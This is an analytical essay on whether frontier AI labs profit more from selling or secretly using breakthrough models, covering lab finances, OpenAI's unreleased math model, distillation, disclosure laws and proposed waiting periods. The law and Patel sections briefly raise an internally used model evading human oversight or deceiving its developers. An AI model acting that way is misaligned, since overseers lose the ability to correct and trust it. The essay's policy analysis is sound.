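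DeepSeek is the clearest case of a lab paid for by trading profits, which came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. High-Flyer reportedly made about 5 billion yuan ($740 million) a year, according to 虎嗅网's *500亿，梁文锋“不学”任正非了* (2026), a Chinese article on DeepSeek's first outside funding. This money let DeepSeek do research without much concern for sales and give away its models' weights. A lab with the same income could keep its models secret instead.

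High-Flyer's money was enough to build a strong lab but not to keep up with rising costs. The same article puts one training run of DeepSeek's V4 model at more than $500 million, about two thirds of the fund's reported annual profit. Competitors were also offering DeepSeek's researchers very large salaries. DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in a funding round that closed in June 2026, including 20 billion yuan from its founder, Liang Wenfeng. By August it was seeking another 50 billion yuan, according to 虎嗅网's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026).

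That second article also shows that trading income is unreliable. High-Flyer's funds gained an average of 56.55% in 2025, but in July 2026 all nine that disclosed results lost more than 20%. Aschenbrenner's fund nearly collapsed in the same month. A lab that depends on trading could lose income just when investors are least willing to make up the loss.

High-Flyer had used machine learning for years before it founded DeepSeek, and there is no public evidence that DeepSeek's language models generate High-Flyer's trading profits. The case shows that trading can fund a lab, but it doesn't show that a lab's model can beat the market.

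Trading could also damage a lab's existing business. Anthropic, for example, would be competing with its own customers and one of its shareholders. It is developing an AI risk analyst with the hedge fund Millennium, as 金融界 reported in August 2026, and Hedgeweek's *ExodusPoint partners with Anthropic* reported a partnership with another hedge fund in September. Jane Street, a trading firm that owns Anthropic shares, earned $39.6 billion in net trading revenue in 2025, according to 桦林舞王's Chinese profile of the firm, *美国版“幻方量化”，没做DeepSeek，但押注Anthropic爆赚50倍* (2026). Even if Anthropic captured all of that revenue, it would cover 56% of the year's compute commitments before trading costs.

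### Selling software instead of the model

A lab could have its secret model write an accounting program or a computer game and sell only the finished product. Unlike a user of Claude Code, a customer who buys an accounting program can't send requests to the model behind it. If the program runs on the lab's computers, the customer doesn't even see the code.

Companies and governments spend more than $1 trillion a year on software, so a 1% share of that spending would bring in over $10 billion. Software revenue is also more likely than trading profits to outlast the lab's lead, because businesses dislike replacing programs they depend on.

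But writing code is often the cheaper part of building a software business. Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014, when the company had about 55 employees. It was paying mainly for the some 450 million users WhatsApp had attracted over five years. An accounting program needs support staff, links to banks and tax offices, and customers willing to trust it with their records. These are the complementary assets that Teece described, and an AI model that is brilliant at programming provides only some of them.

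A lab also has to sell something that competitors can't produce with the models on the market. Public models make ordinary software cheap to write, so its price will probably fall. A secret model would have its greatest advantage in programs too complex for public models, but rivals would start closing that gap within months. Some analysts think labs should move from APIs to products anyway. A lab that wants to fund a breakthrough with new products should start building that business well before the breakthrough.

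### Drugs and licences

Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, uses private AI models to design drugs. In 2021, DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, along with its code. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins bind to potential drugs. When DeepMind and Isomorphic published it in May 2024, however, outsiders could use it only through a website that limited daily use and banned commercial use, while Isomorphic had full access. DeepMind released the code for academic use six months later. By then, outside groups had begun publishing similar models. In February 2026, Isomorphic announced a much stronger drug-design system and published its results but not the method.

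Isomorphic's early income came from partners. In January 2024, the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay it a combined $82.5 million upfront, and up to about $2.9 billion more if the research succeeded. The upfront payments would cover about ten hours of Anthropic's compute commitments. Isomorphic still needed to raise $600 million from investors in 2025.

Isomorphic's slow progress towards a product has little to do with secrecy. Demis Hassabis, who runs both Isomorphic and DeepMind, had hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of 2025 but later moved the target to the end of 2026. Trials usually take six to eight years, and around nine in ten drugs that enter them fail. A successful drug can earn a huge amount. Merck's cancer drug Keytruda brought in $29.5 billion in 2024. A better model might help choose drugs that fail less often, but doctors would still have to wait to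 see how the drugs affect patients.

A lab can license a discovery and leave the trials to someone else, but it then receives only part of the value, even if the discovery is very important. Stanford University and the University of California licensed the Cohen–Boyer patents, which covered an early method of gene splicing, to 468 companies. Over the life of the patents, the universities earned about $255 million, or about 0.7% of the licensees' estimated $35 billion in product sales.

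Patents work better for drugs than for most inventions, and they largely solve Arrow's problem because a buyer can inspect a patented molecule without being free to use it. The lab has to publish the molecule, but it can keep the model that found it secret. It can't protect a mathematical proof or a scientific law this way, because nobody can patent either. A lab may also weaken its own patent claim by saying publicly that its scientists contributed little, since an American appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor.

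### Anthropic moves into biology

Anthropic has been building up its own biology research while selling AI to other biologists. In spring 2026 it reportedly bought Coefficient Bio, a New York startup, for about $400 million in shares. Neither company had confirmed the purchase when Fierce Biotech published *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal*. Coefficient had fewer than ten employees, according to BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*, so the reported price was more than $40 million per employee. The same article lists the drug companies Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie among Claude's users.

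Anthropic also formed its own life-science research group that spring and opened a laboratory near San Francisco. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026) reports that the company wants to make life-science research and development ten times faster. Anthropic also has a drug programme, but according to the trade publication R&D World, the head of its life-science work, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, did not say what would happen to any promising drugs. R&D World doubts that Anthropic is a drug developer and thinks it wants to look like one to the scientists who buy its software. If so, the biology work is partly a way to sell more access to Claude.

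On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced its laboratory's first finding. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system has repeated stretches of DNA that resemble part of CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. About 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). They collected more than 200,000 enzymes of one type, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Human scientists then tested the system in the laboratory, but nobody yet knows what it does.

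The search used about 210 million tokens, which would cost $4,200 at Claude Opus 5.5's output price of $20 per million. But *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) notes that the enzyme system may turn out to have no practical use. Finding out will take laboratory work, which the model can't do as quickly as the search.

### The dispute with the Copenhagen researchers

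Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had not published its findings but had shared some of them with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) recounts his worry that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. The company answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its molecular biology team couldn't read them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

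Mestre later told CNN that the two groups had made "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he couldn't prove that it had. He thought it more likely that human experts had guided the search more than Anthropic's announcement suggested. *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* offers some support for this. It points out that Anthropic's technical report describes a later stage of analysis in which scientists gave directions and Claude wrote the code, but the first search ran without human intervention. Other biologists also knew about related systems, so two groups could easily have found this one independently.

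A lab can lose a customer's trust without any proof of wrongdoing. The public evidence doesn't show that Anthropic used Mestre's data, but *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, a Spanish news report (Martínez Ron, 2026), quotes him as saying that he would leave Claude and recommend that others look for alternatives. Customers can't check what happens to their conversations on Anthropic's computers, and a drug company has far more money at stake in its unpublished research than one university team.

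Even a small loss of trust could cost more than the new business earns. At its October run rate, Anthropic earns roughly $65 billion a year from businesses and developers. If customers moved 1% of that spending elsewhere, Anthropic would lose about $650 million a year. That is more than the trading formula gives for an edge of 0.2% and nearly eight times what Isomorphic's first two partners paid at signing.

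The danger would be greater for a lab with a secret breakthrough. Suppose it sold drug companies a weaker model while its own scientists used a much better one to look for drugs. Those companies would be sending their research questions to a competitor with better tools, and would have good reason to switch to another lab. The lab could promise to stay out of its customers' fields, but it would then give up some of the most profitable uses of the model. Using the model to cut its own costs avoids this conflict because no customer sells that service to the lab. Trading in its own name avoids it only if the lab is willing to lose trading firms as customers.

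## What would outsiders notice even if nothing were sold?

A lab that sold nothing could probably hide its weights and most of its methods, but it would struggle to hide that it had made a breakthrough. It would still want credit, investment and a great many computers, and its employees would still have friends at other labs. The table shows what rivals could learn from each of these signs, none of which reveals the weights.

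| Sign | That the capability exists | How strong it is | How the lab produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | Proof | A good measure, in one field | A few clues |
| Staff who leave or talk | Strong evidence | A rough idea | Possibly a lot, if they join a rival |
| Fundraising claims | Weak evidence | Very little | The general direction at most |
| Changes in the use of compute | A hint | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

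### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model that nobody outside the company could use. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the model only as an "internal frontier model". The manuscripts fall into 372 families of results, according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026). A month earlier, the same model had produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

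The release left little doubt that the capability exists. Many of the proofs come with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, so a sceptic doesn't have to trust OpenAI. These proofs also make it easier to raise money on a hidden model, because an investor can verify them and conclude that the lab has something remarkable without seeing the model.

Rivals also learned a lot about the model's strength. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, and it produced publishable results on roughly one in eleven. On average, each result took about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, which suggests that the ability is mostly in the model itself and that a rival needn't build an elaborate team of agents to match it. The rival would still have to work out how OpenAI trained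 the model.

The October release was the largest of several. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented ten results and mentioned another from May, when an unreleased model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Competitors could therefore follow OpenAI's progress from May to October without buying anything.

Showing off a hidden model also creates pressure to release it. A week before the manuscripts appeared, an independent group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI asked labs to stop testing hard problems on private models. The group warned of a "two-tier system" in which labs advance faster than everyone else. It also wanted labs to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, which would let rivals measure the model more precisely. OpenAI says it is working on a responsible release.

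### How much could a rival learn from finished proofs?

Finished proofs are good training material, but there are too few of them to copy a model. If the manuscripts average 15,000 tokens, they contain about 11 million tokens. Epoch AI estimated 4 billion tokens for distilling DeepSeek-R1, about 370 times as many. Adding the Lean versions could make the collection several times larger, but it would still be far smaller than that.

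A proof also omits most of the work behind it, including the hours of false starts and the reasons for abandoning them. It still teaches more than a bare answer, because it gives every step of the final argument. OpenAI published only ten summaries of the model's reasoning. In Jiang's experiment on defences against distillation, removing the reasoning from a teacher model's answers cut the student model's mathematics score by more than half.

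Rivals could get more out of the proofs by using them as exercises. Problems stated in Lean suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check each attempt. A weaker model would fail nearly every time at first and learn nothing from failing. To help it, its developer could supply most of the proof and ask for the ending, then gradually supply less. This might work well for some of the problems, but there are only 372 families of results, and Lambert describes a typical set for the first stage of post-training as having about a million prompts.

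The biggest difference between the manuscripts and an API is that OpenAI chose the questions in the manuscripts, while an API customer training a copy can ask for whatever the copy most needs, millions of times. A rival that wanted an AI researcher would find no examples in a mathematics paper of diagnosing failed training runs or choosing experiments. Perhaps the manuscripts are most useful to a rival as a test. It can try the same problems on its own model, before training on the solutions, to see how far behind it is.

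### Staff, investors and computers

In November 2023, the press reported that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve grade-school mathematics problems. Outsiders guessed from the name that it combined two older techniques, Q-learning and A* search. They knew the project existed and had a vague idea of its strength, but that wasn't enough for anyone to match it publicly before o1 came out. The employees who told Axios in November 2026 about far more powerful unreleased models revealed no more about how the labs had built them.

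Staff who change jobs can do much more damage to a secret. A researcher can tell new colleagues which of ten ideas worked without taking any documents. Trade secret law forbids passing on confidential methods, but what someone remembers is hard to police, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce agreements that keep people from joining a competitor. A resignation by itself is a poor sign of a breakthrough, since people also leave over money, exhaustion or disagreements.

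Fundraising claims are weaker evidence of a breakthrough, because every lab has a reason to make them. Anthropic told investors that its future depends on AI that improves AI, but a rival would have guessed that already. Safe Superintelligence raised about $3 billion while revealing almost nothing. Rivals could conclude that investors had faith in its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, but not that he had found a breakthrough.

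Outsiders can learn more from a lab's use of compute if they can see how the lab divides it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a shift of compute and staff towards internal use can show how quickly a lab is automating its research. Outsiders normally see only the total. Suppose a lab spends 48 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, as Anthropic did in the second quarter of 2026, and three eighths of that, or 18 cents, goes to research. If the lab doubles its research compute, its compute spending rises to 66 cents. An analyst would notice the increase in the accounts but couldn't tell what caused it. Anthropic rented $5 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter, and either a breakthrough or a rush of customers could lead to a bill like that.

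Some labs now voluntarily reveal part of the split. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. Competitors can read these figures too, and Charnock and colleagues warn that reporting a large shift towards internal use could prompt other labs to speed up their own automated research. They suggest publishing broad summaries and giving the sensitive numbers only to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements.

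### What the law makes a lab disclose

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, have nearly identical rules on internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) sets them out section by section. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model in internal use gets around human oversight. Every quarter it must also send the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments for internal use.

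The developer must also report critical safety incidents and note whether they involved internal use. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, but both require a report within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB 53 protects employees who work on such risks if they raise concerns.

A lab must publish a report on a particular model only when it makes the model available to someone outside the company. A rival reading the public documents would therefore learn about the lab's procedures but very little about a hidden breakthrough. State officials would learn more, though the laws entitle them only to a summary.

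Kwon and Casper think that a company using its own model for commercial work inside the European Union probably falls under the EU's AI Act, although nobody has tested the Act's boundaries. But the EU's code of practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act, has a similar limit. It requires a detailed report on a model's abilities only when the developer puts the model on the market. Until then, officials mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents. The detailed report must explain how the developer has used the model, including to build other models, so some facts about a secret period would come out afterwards.

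Kwon and Casper found three gaps in the rules in January 2026. The first concerns which models are covered. Both state laws require a lab to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. A model can go from an experiment to something the whole company relies on with no single day when its use became extensive.

The second gap is that an assessment describes an internal model at one moment, but the model keeps changing. A lab might assess a model in January, then retrain it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March it could be far more capable. The lab decides which changes are large enough to disclose, and it could judge each one too small.

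The third gap is that regulators can't easily check what a lab tells them. They receive summaries without the test results, and they can't ask about a model they have never heard of. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models. A proposed federal law would let officials demand code and weights, but they would first have to know whom to ask. The law's penalty is a ban on releasing the model, which wouldn't deter a lab that didn't plan to release it.

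Another problem, which Charnock and colleagues pointed out in April, is that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what a lab should reveal about internal use. They suggest that labs report, among other things, scores on tests of AI research, how long models work without human direction, and what share of the changes to a lab's training software a human expert reviews. Labs would update their reports every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They would also describe broadly how their internal models differ in ability from their public ones. If labs published that description, competitors would learn the size of the gap, but not how to close it.

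### What a listed company must tell shareholders

Since going public in the United States, Anthropic has also had to publish regular accounts, describe the main risks to its business and explain trends that it expects to affect its results. It doesn't have to announce every discovery. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* that shareholders can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, but can if the silence makes something the company said misleading. A listed lab could therefore keep quiet about a new training method, but it couldn't tell investors that its public models were its best if it had a much stronger one in-house.

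Being listed also makes it harder for a company to show the secret to a few chosen investors, because it generally can't give important news to some shareholders before others. It can tell investors who agree to keep the news confidential, but they then can't lawfully trade on it. Employees who know about the breakthrough can't either. A long ban on selling their shares would be unpopular, and staff outside the project would realize from it that something was going on.

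These rules protect investors, and the documents reflect that. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that it contains little about the risks to people other than investors. Even a very long list of risks need not describe the company's best unreleased model.

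Investors react to news about such models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November after the company announced a delay to its next model. Journalists and analysts now have a financial reason to look for signs of what the company is doing internally.

### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed the delay as part of a legal limit on how quickly AI can improve itself (Amodei, 2026). A lab that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

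Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter wait to pressure from investors to keep up with competitors. In October, Mowshowitz had read the company's prospectus as ruling out any slowdown that its competitors didn't share, so even 14 days is slightly more than he expected.

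If a lab had to wait two or three months before using a new model for AI research, a regulator would have to know that the model existed and when the wait began. The rule wouldn't by itself reveal the model to the public, because the lab could keep it hidden and use it for other work. But the lab would give up less by serving customers with the model during the wait, since it couldn't use it for AI research then anyway.

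The most common objection is that the wait is too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, to estimate the effect. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the point when AI can fully automate AI research by about two months, and the point when it can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

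Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and got a similar answer for superintelligence. They say the delay is short because researchers keep using the best AI model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. The two estimates rely on the same forecasting model, so their agreement adds little confidence, but the explanation is convincing without the numbers.

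The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is another weakness. A lab could improve its model in many small steps and argue that none of them was significant, which is the problem Kwon and Casper found in existing law. In the estimates, Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether the lab was obeying. Amodei would address this by placing independent evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access, but the public would learn from them only if they could publish what they found.

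### Patel's amendment

Two days after Amodei's essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed that no lab be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. Labs could take the time they needed to make the model safe before releasing it. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for AI research until Fable, the public version with safeguards, had been on sale for 90 days.

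Then, before a lab's research model began speeding up the lab's research, everyone would see roughly what the model could do. The lab could keep its weights and training method secret, but it could no longer choose between selling a breakthrough and hiding it, at least if it wanted to use the breakthrough for AI research.

Some people object that the best models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a lab that doesn't trust a model enough to release it certainly shouldn't trust it to build the next one. This is a strong answer if the danger is that the model might deceive its developers, but a weaker one if the danger comes from the user. A model that faithfully helps with hacking may be fairly safe when only a lab's vetted staff can use it and very dangerous when a criminal can. Patel argues that a lab needs the monitoring that would stop the criminal anyway before it automates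 its research, but a lab could reasonably think it had solved one problem before the other.

The amendment would also help copiers. If a lab launched a model on 1 February 2027, it could begin using it for AI research on 2 May. A foreign rival that ignored the rule could start collecting outputs on launch day. If training took three months, as in Epoch AI's example, the rival would have its copy at about the same time. The copy would probably be worse than the original, but the lab would have lost its head start from internal use. Patel suggests that the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. This would protect the lab somewhat, but requests for such research are hard to distinguish from ordinary programming requests, and refusing them would also hide the ability that outsiders most need to see.

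A reluctant lab might comply in name only, by charging so much that hardly anyone used the model or by releasing a version with many of its abilities switched off. The rule would need to define how available the public version had to be and how similar to the internal model. A proper release also takes work on safeguards, interfaces and legal checks that a model for internal use doesn't need. Patel sees the resulting delay as a benefit to humanity, but a lab that faced it alone would see it as a loss, so he wants the rule to cover the whole industry.

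### Would openness speed up rivals?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2025 against developing highly advanced AI in secret. If a lab did so, only the lab's few specialists could look for faults in the system, and only its leaders would know enough to decide how to use it. He proposed that labs publish their most relevant internal measurements, let employees describe how they use their models, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use.

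Kokotajlo once worried that announcing milestones would make competitors race harder. He changed his mind because he expected them to race about as hard as they could anyway. A critic replied that his proposals would still help competitors a great deal by pointing them to the right line of research, persuading investors to fund it and exposing the models to distillation. Another participant thought that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is happening already, so openness would mainly inform everyone else. The critic suggested that the disagreement might depend on how much the proposals would speed competitors up, but neither of them gave a measurement. The other participant thought it mattered more whether American labs would spend more on safety if their American rivals were further behind.

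The proposals differ in how much they would give away. Disclosing internal measurements would reveal that a capability exists and how strong it is, but the 722 manuscripts already did that for mathematics. Giving researchers access risks distillation, but the lab can limit that risk. If each of 10,000 researchers could generate a million tokens, they could produce 10 billion in total, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for distilling R1. A rival would need about 4,000 of them to hand over everything they generated, which would be hard to arrange unnoticed. What employees say is much harder to limit, and one remark about which training method worked could save a rival months of failed experiments.

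## When does keeping a breakthrough in-house pay better than selling it?

For most labs today, selling a breakthrough pays better than hiding it. Hiding it can pay better if rivals are far behind, or if being first to build much stronger AI is worth so much that ordinary sales hardly matter. Disagreements about what labs will do are mostly about how much being first is worth.

### A rule for the decision

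A lab that has just finished a much better model can compare six months of selling it with six months of keeping it in-house. Keeping it pays better when:

W × d + U > M

W is what a month of lead is worth to the lab, and d is the number of months of lead it would lose by selling. U is the value of using the machines for research instead of serving the new model's customers. M is the profit from selling the model.

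The numbers that follow are illustrative. In the earlier six-month example, a breakthrough that sold twice as fast as Anthropic's recent models would bring in an extra $30 billion. If a fifth of that went on costs the lab has only when it sells, such as support staff and cloud companies' commissions, M would be $24 billion. This leaves out the cost of the machines, because the lab pays for them either way. Suppose the machines that would serve these customers cost $6 billion for half a year and are worth the same amount to the lab's researchers, so U is $6 billion. If rivals would need eight months to match a hidden model and six to match one on sale, d is 2. A month of lead must then be worth more than:

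($24 billion − $6 billion) / 2 = $9 billion

A month of lead is worth much less than that if it only protects prices. In the earlier example, each month before a rival caught up let the lab avoid $2.7 billion in price cuts. Losing two months by selling would cost it $5.4 billion, and the lab would still be $12.6 billion better off if it sold.

The result changes a great deal with the lab's position:

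| Lab | M | U | d | W must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $24 billion | $6 billion | 2 months | $9 billion |
| Near rival | $24 billion | $6 billion | 0.5 months | $36 billion |
| Distant rival | $12 billion | $6 billion | 4 months | $1.5 billion |
| Short of funds | $48 billion | $6 billion | 2 months | $21 billion |

A lab whose nearest rival is one month behind can lose at most one month of its lead, and the table uses an assumed loss of half a month from selling. The rival's arrival affects M in two opposite ways. Customers will pay less for an advantage that is about to disappear, but more of them will leave a lab that offers nothing new. The table is based on the assumption that these effects cancel out.

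If the nearest rival is a year behind, customers have no better alternative, so a lab that hides its new model can keep selling them its older ones. It loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought. Rivals also have more to learn from the new model, so selling it would shorten the lab's lead by more months. On these numbers hiding the model pays, because even the $2.7 billion from protecting prices is more than the $1.5 billion needed. But a lab with no competition could also charge a very high price for the new model. If that raised M to $40 billion, W would have to exceed $8.5 billion, and protecting prices would again not be enough to justify hiding the model.

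The lab that is short of funds makes the same $24 billion as the lab in the starting example, but its profit counts double in the table because each dollar is worth more to it. Without the money, it might have to give up machines or raise funds on bad terms.

### How much is a month of lead worth?

Stix and colleagues argued in April 2025 that W could become enormous, because automated research favours whoever is already ahead. If one lab gets so far ahead that nobody can catch it, the income from selling access along the way will be small by comparison. They also expect labs in such a race to stop telling competitors about their progress.

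A lab that believes this can justify secrecy with a very small gain in its chance of being first. Suppose being first to build superintelligence were worth $10 trillion. A one-month lead would be worth $9 billion if it raised that chance by only 0.09 percentage points. Nobody can measure a probability that precisely, so the decision would depend almost entirely on whether the lab's leaders believe being first is worth that much.

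Part of the evidence for a winner-takes-all race favours selling a model over keeping it in-house. GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million to train but only a few cents per query to run, according to the International AI Safety Report, which Stix and colleagues cite. High initial costs and low running costs favour the market leader only if it sells to a great many customers, so the case for hiding a model has to rest on AI research speeding itself up.

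Patel argues that labs will hold back more as releasing a model becomes more burdensome and less important to them. A public model needs safeguards, an interface, secure arrangements with cloud companies, and training in skills such as making slides. Patel also thinks AI may be only a year or two from doing some office jobs from start to finish. Each release could then threaten another group of workers, and labs might fear that governments would punish them for it. He expects a lab to earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of its present AI.

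Patel's release costs would reduce M, but probably not by enough to settle the choice between keeping and selling today. Even spending $2 billion to prepare a release would lower the required W only from $9 billion to $8 billion. Public anger could cost a lab much more, but people might be even angrier if they caught a lab hiding a model that could replace them. Patel's argument, like Stix and colleagues', therefore depends mainly on W.

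By contrast, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect labs to profit more from AI that can do ordinary work than from AI that only does research. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and they attribute only about a fifth of that to research and development. More equipment per worker accounted for around half. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so AI that can do ordinary work has a far larger market.

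They add, much as Teece did, that most of the benefit of research goes to others. This is a weaker objection to secret research, because a lab that hides its results is trying to keep more of the benefit.

AI research might still be an exception, because better AI researchers could develop still better ones on the same machines. Erdil and Barnett doubt that this would go far. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and extra researchers may be a poor substitute for it. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula gives research output Y from the amount of research labour L and the amount of compute K, here with equal weights:

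Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for σ, the elasticity of substitution, between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.43. If the same value applies to research labour (L) and compute (K), and both start at 1, output (Y) is 1. With the same compute, ten times as much research labour raises output to only 2.4, and a hundred times as much raises it to 3.7. No amount of research labour could raise it above about 5. If σ were 1 or more, there would be no such ceiling.

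Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, as Erdil and Barnett acknowledge, and manufacturing may be a poor guide. Even if σ is at most 5, the advantage could still be large.

Erdil and Barnett also predicted that AI would take over many ordinary jobs before it could do all of a researcher's work. They judged that only 6 of a medical scientist's 14 typical tasks rely on abstract reasoning alone. AI research suits AI much better than medicine does, because almost all of the research happens on computers. So far AI has advanced faster in the labs' own research than Erdil and Barnett's account would suggest, while Patel says the data don't yet show it doing whole office jobs. But AI hasn't fully replaced researchers either, so the prediction could still come true.

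The best recent evidence on W comes from METR, an organisation that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR had unusual access to the company, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautions that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. People still seem to direct most of the work, since Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute during one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

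If research is twice as fast, each month of lead contains twice as much progress. Doubling the $2.7 billion from the pricing example gives $5.4 billion, still well short of $9 billion. This adjustment is crude, and W would be far higher if the speedup continued and rivals couldn't match it. The evidence so far suggests that a lead is valuable, but it doesn't show that only one lab can win.

### How valuable are the customers' machines?

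Research may already use most of Anthropic's compute. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes Patel's summary of a leaked letter from Aschenbrenner's hedge fund. The fund, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that more than 70% of the company's compute goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. It put Anthropic's share of all Claude use at roughly a third, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026.

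If they are right, U is limited, because customers use less than 30% of the compute. Giving researchers the customers' entire share would increase their compute by at most 43%. Hiding one new model would free only the machines its customers would have used, since older models would keep running on the rest.

The compute that serves those customers also brings in a lot of money. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. The fund estimates that less than $3 billion of that went to serving customers, who paid the company $17 billion, so each dollar of compute used for customers brought in more than $5. Moving that compute to researchers would pay only if they earned the company more than that per dollar, before counting the value of any lead the lab protects.

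Patel concludes from the fund's figures that labs' main business is making AI improve itself, and that serving users is secondary. But the figures also show that labs need the revenue from users. Anthropic's customers use less than a third of its compute and pay enough to cover all of it, though not all of the company's other costs.

If Erdil and Barnett are right that a shortage of compute holds research back, the machines that serve customers would be more useful to researchers than you would guess from their number. But the money customers pay would be more useful too, because it buys the machines for next year's experiments.

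### How much lead does a sale cost?

Nobody has measured d directly, and it is uncertain even for o1. Selling o1 shortened OpenAI's lead by two months if DeepSeek would have needed six months instead of four without the launch, but not at all if DeepSeek would have finished in January 2025 anyway.

*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* estimates that open-source competitors need 6 to 12 months to distil a leading model and catch up, which is longer than most recent measurements. The estimate covers the whole delay after a sale, not how much sooner competitors catch up because of the sale.

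Anthropic's handling of the METR assessment suggests that it most wants to protect information about its research. The company had the right to remove non-public material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the aim as removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". API customers don't see this kind of information. If a lab's methods matter more to rivals than its outputs do, selling through an API reduces the lab's lead less than publishing how it works would.

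Selling can even lengthen a lead, because customers show a lab where its model fails. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) studies a similar effect among companies that publish their models' weights. In its economic model, a company chooses how open to make its AI model, and software developers then decide which AI model to build on. The company learns from what they build and improves its next AI model, which attracts more developers.

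Jamison and Yu estimated these effects from data on 95 AI models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. Having 100 more developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale where the best model in the data scored 0.575. They concluded that the immediate benefits of openness were less than half its immediate costs, so companies must have expected most of the benefit to come later.

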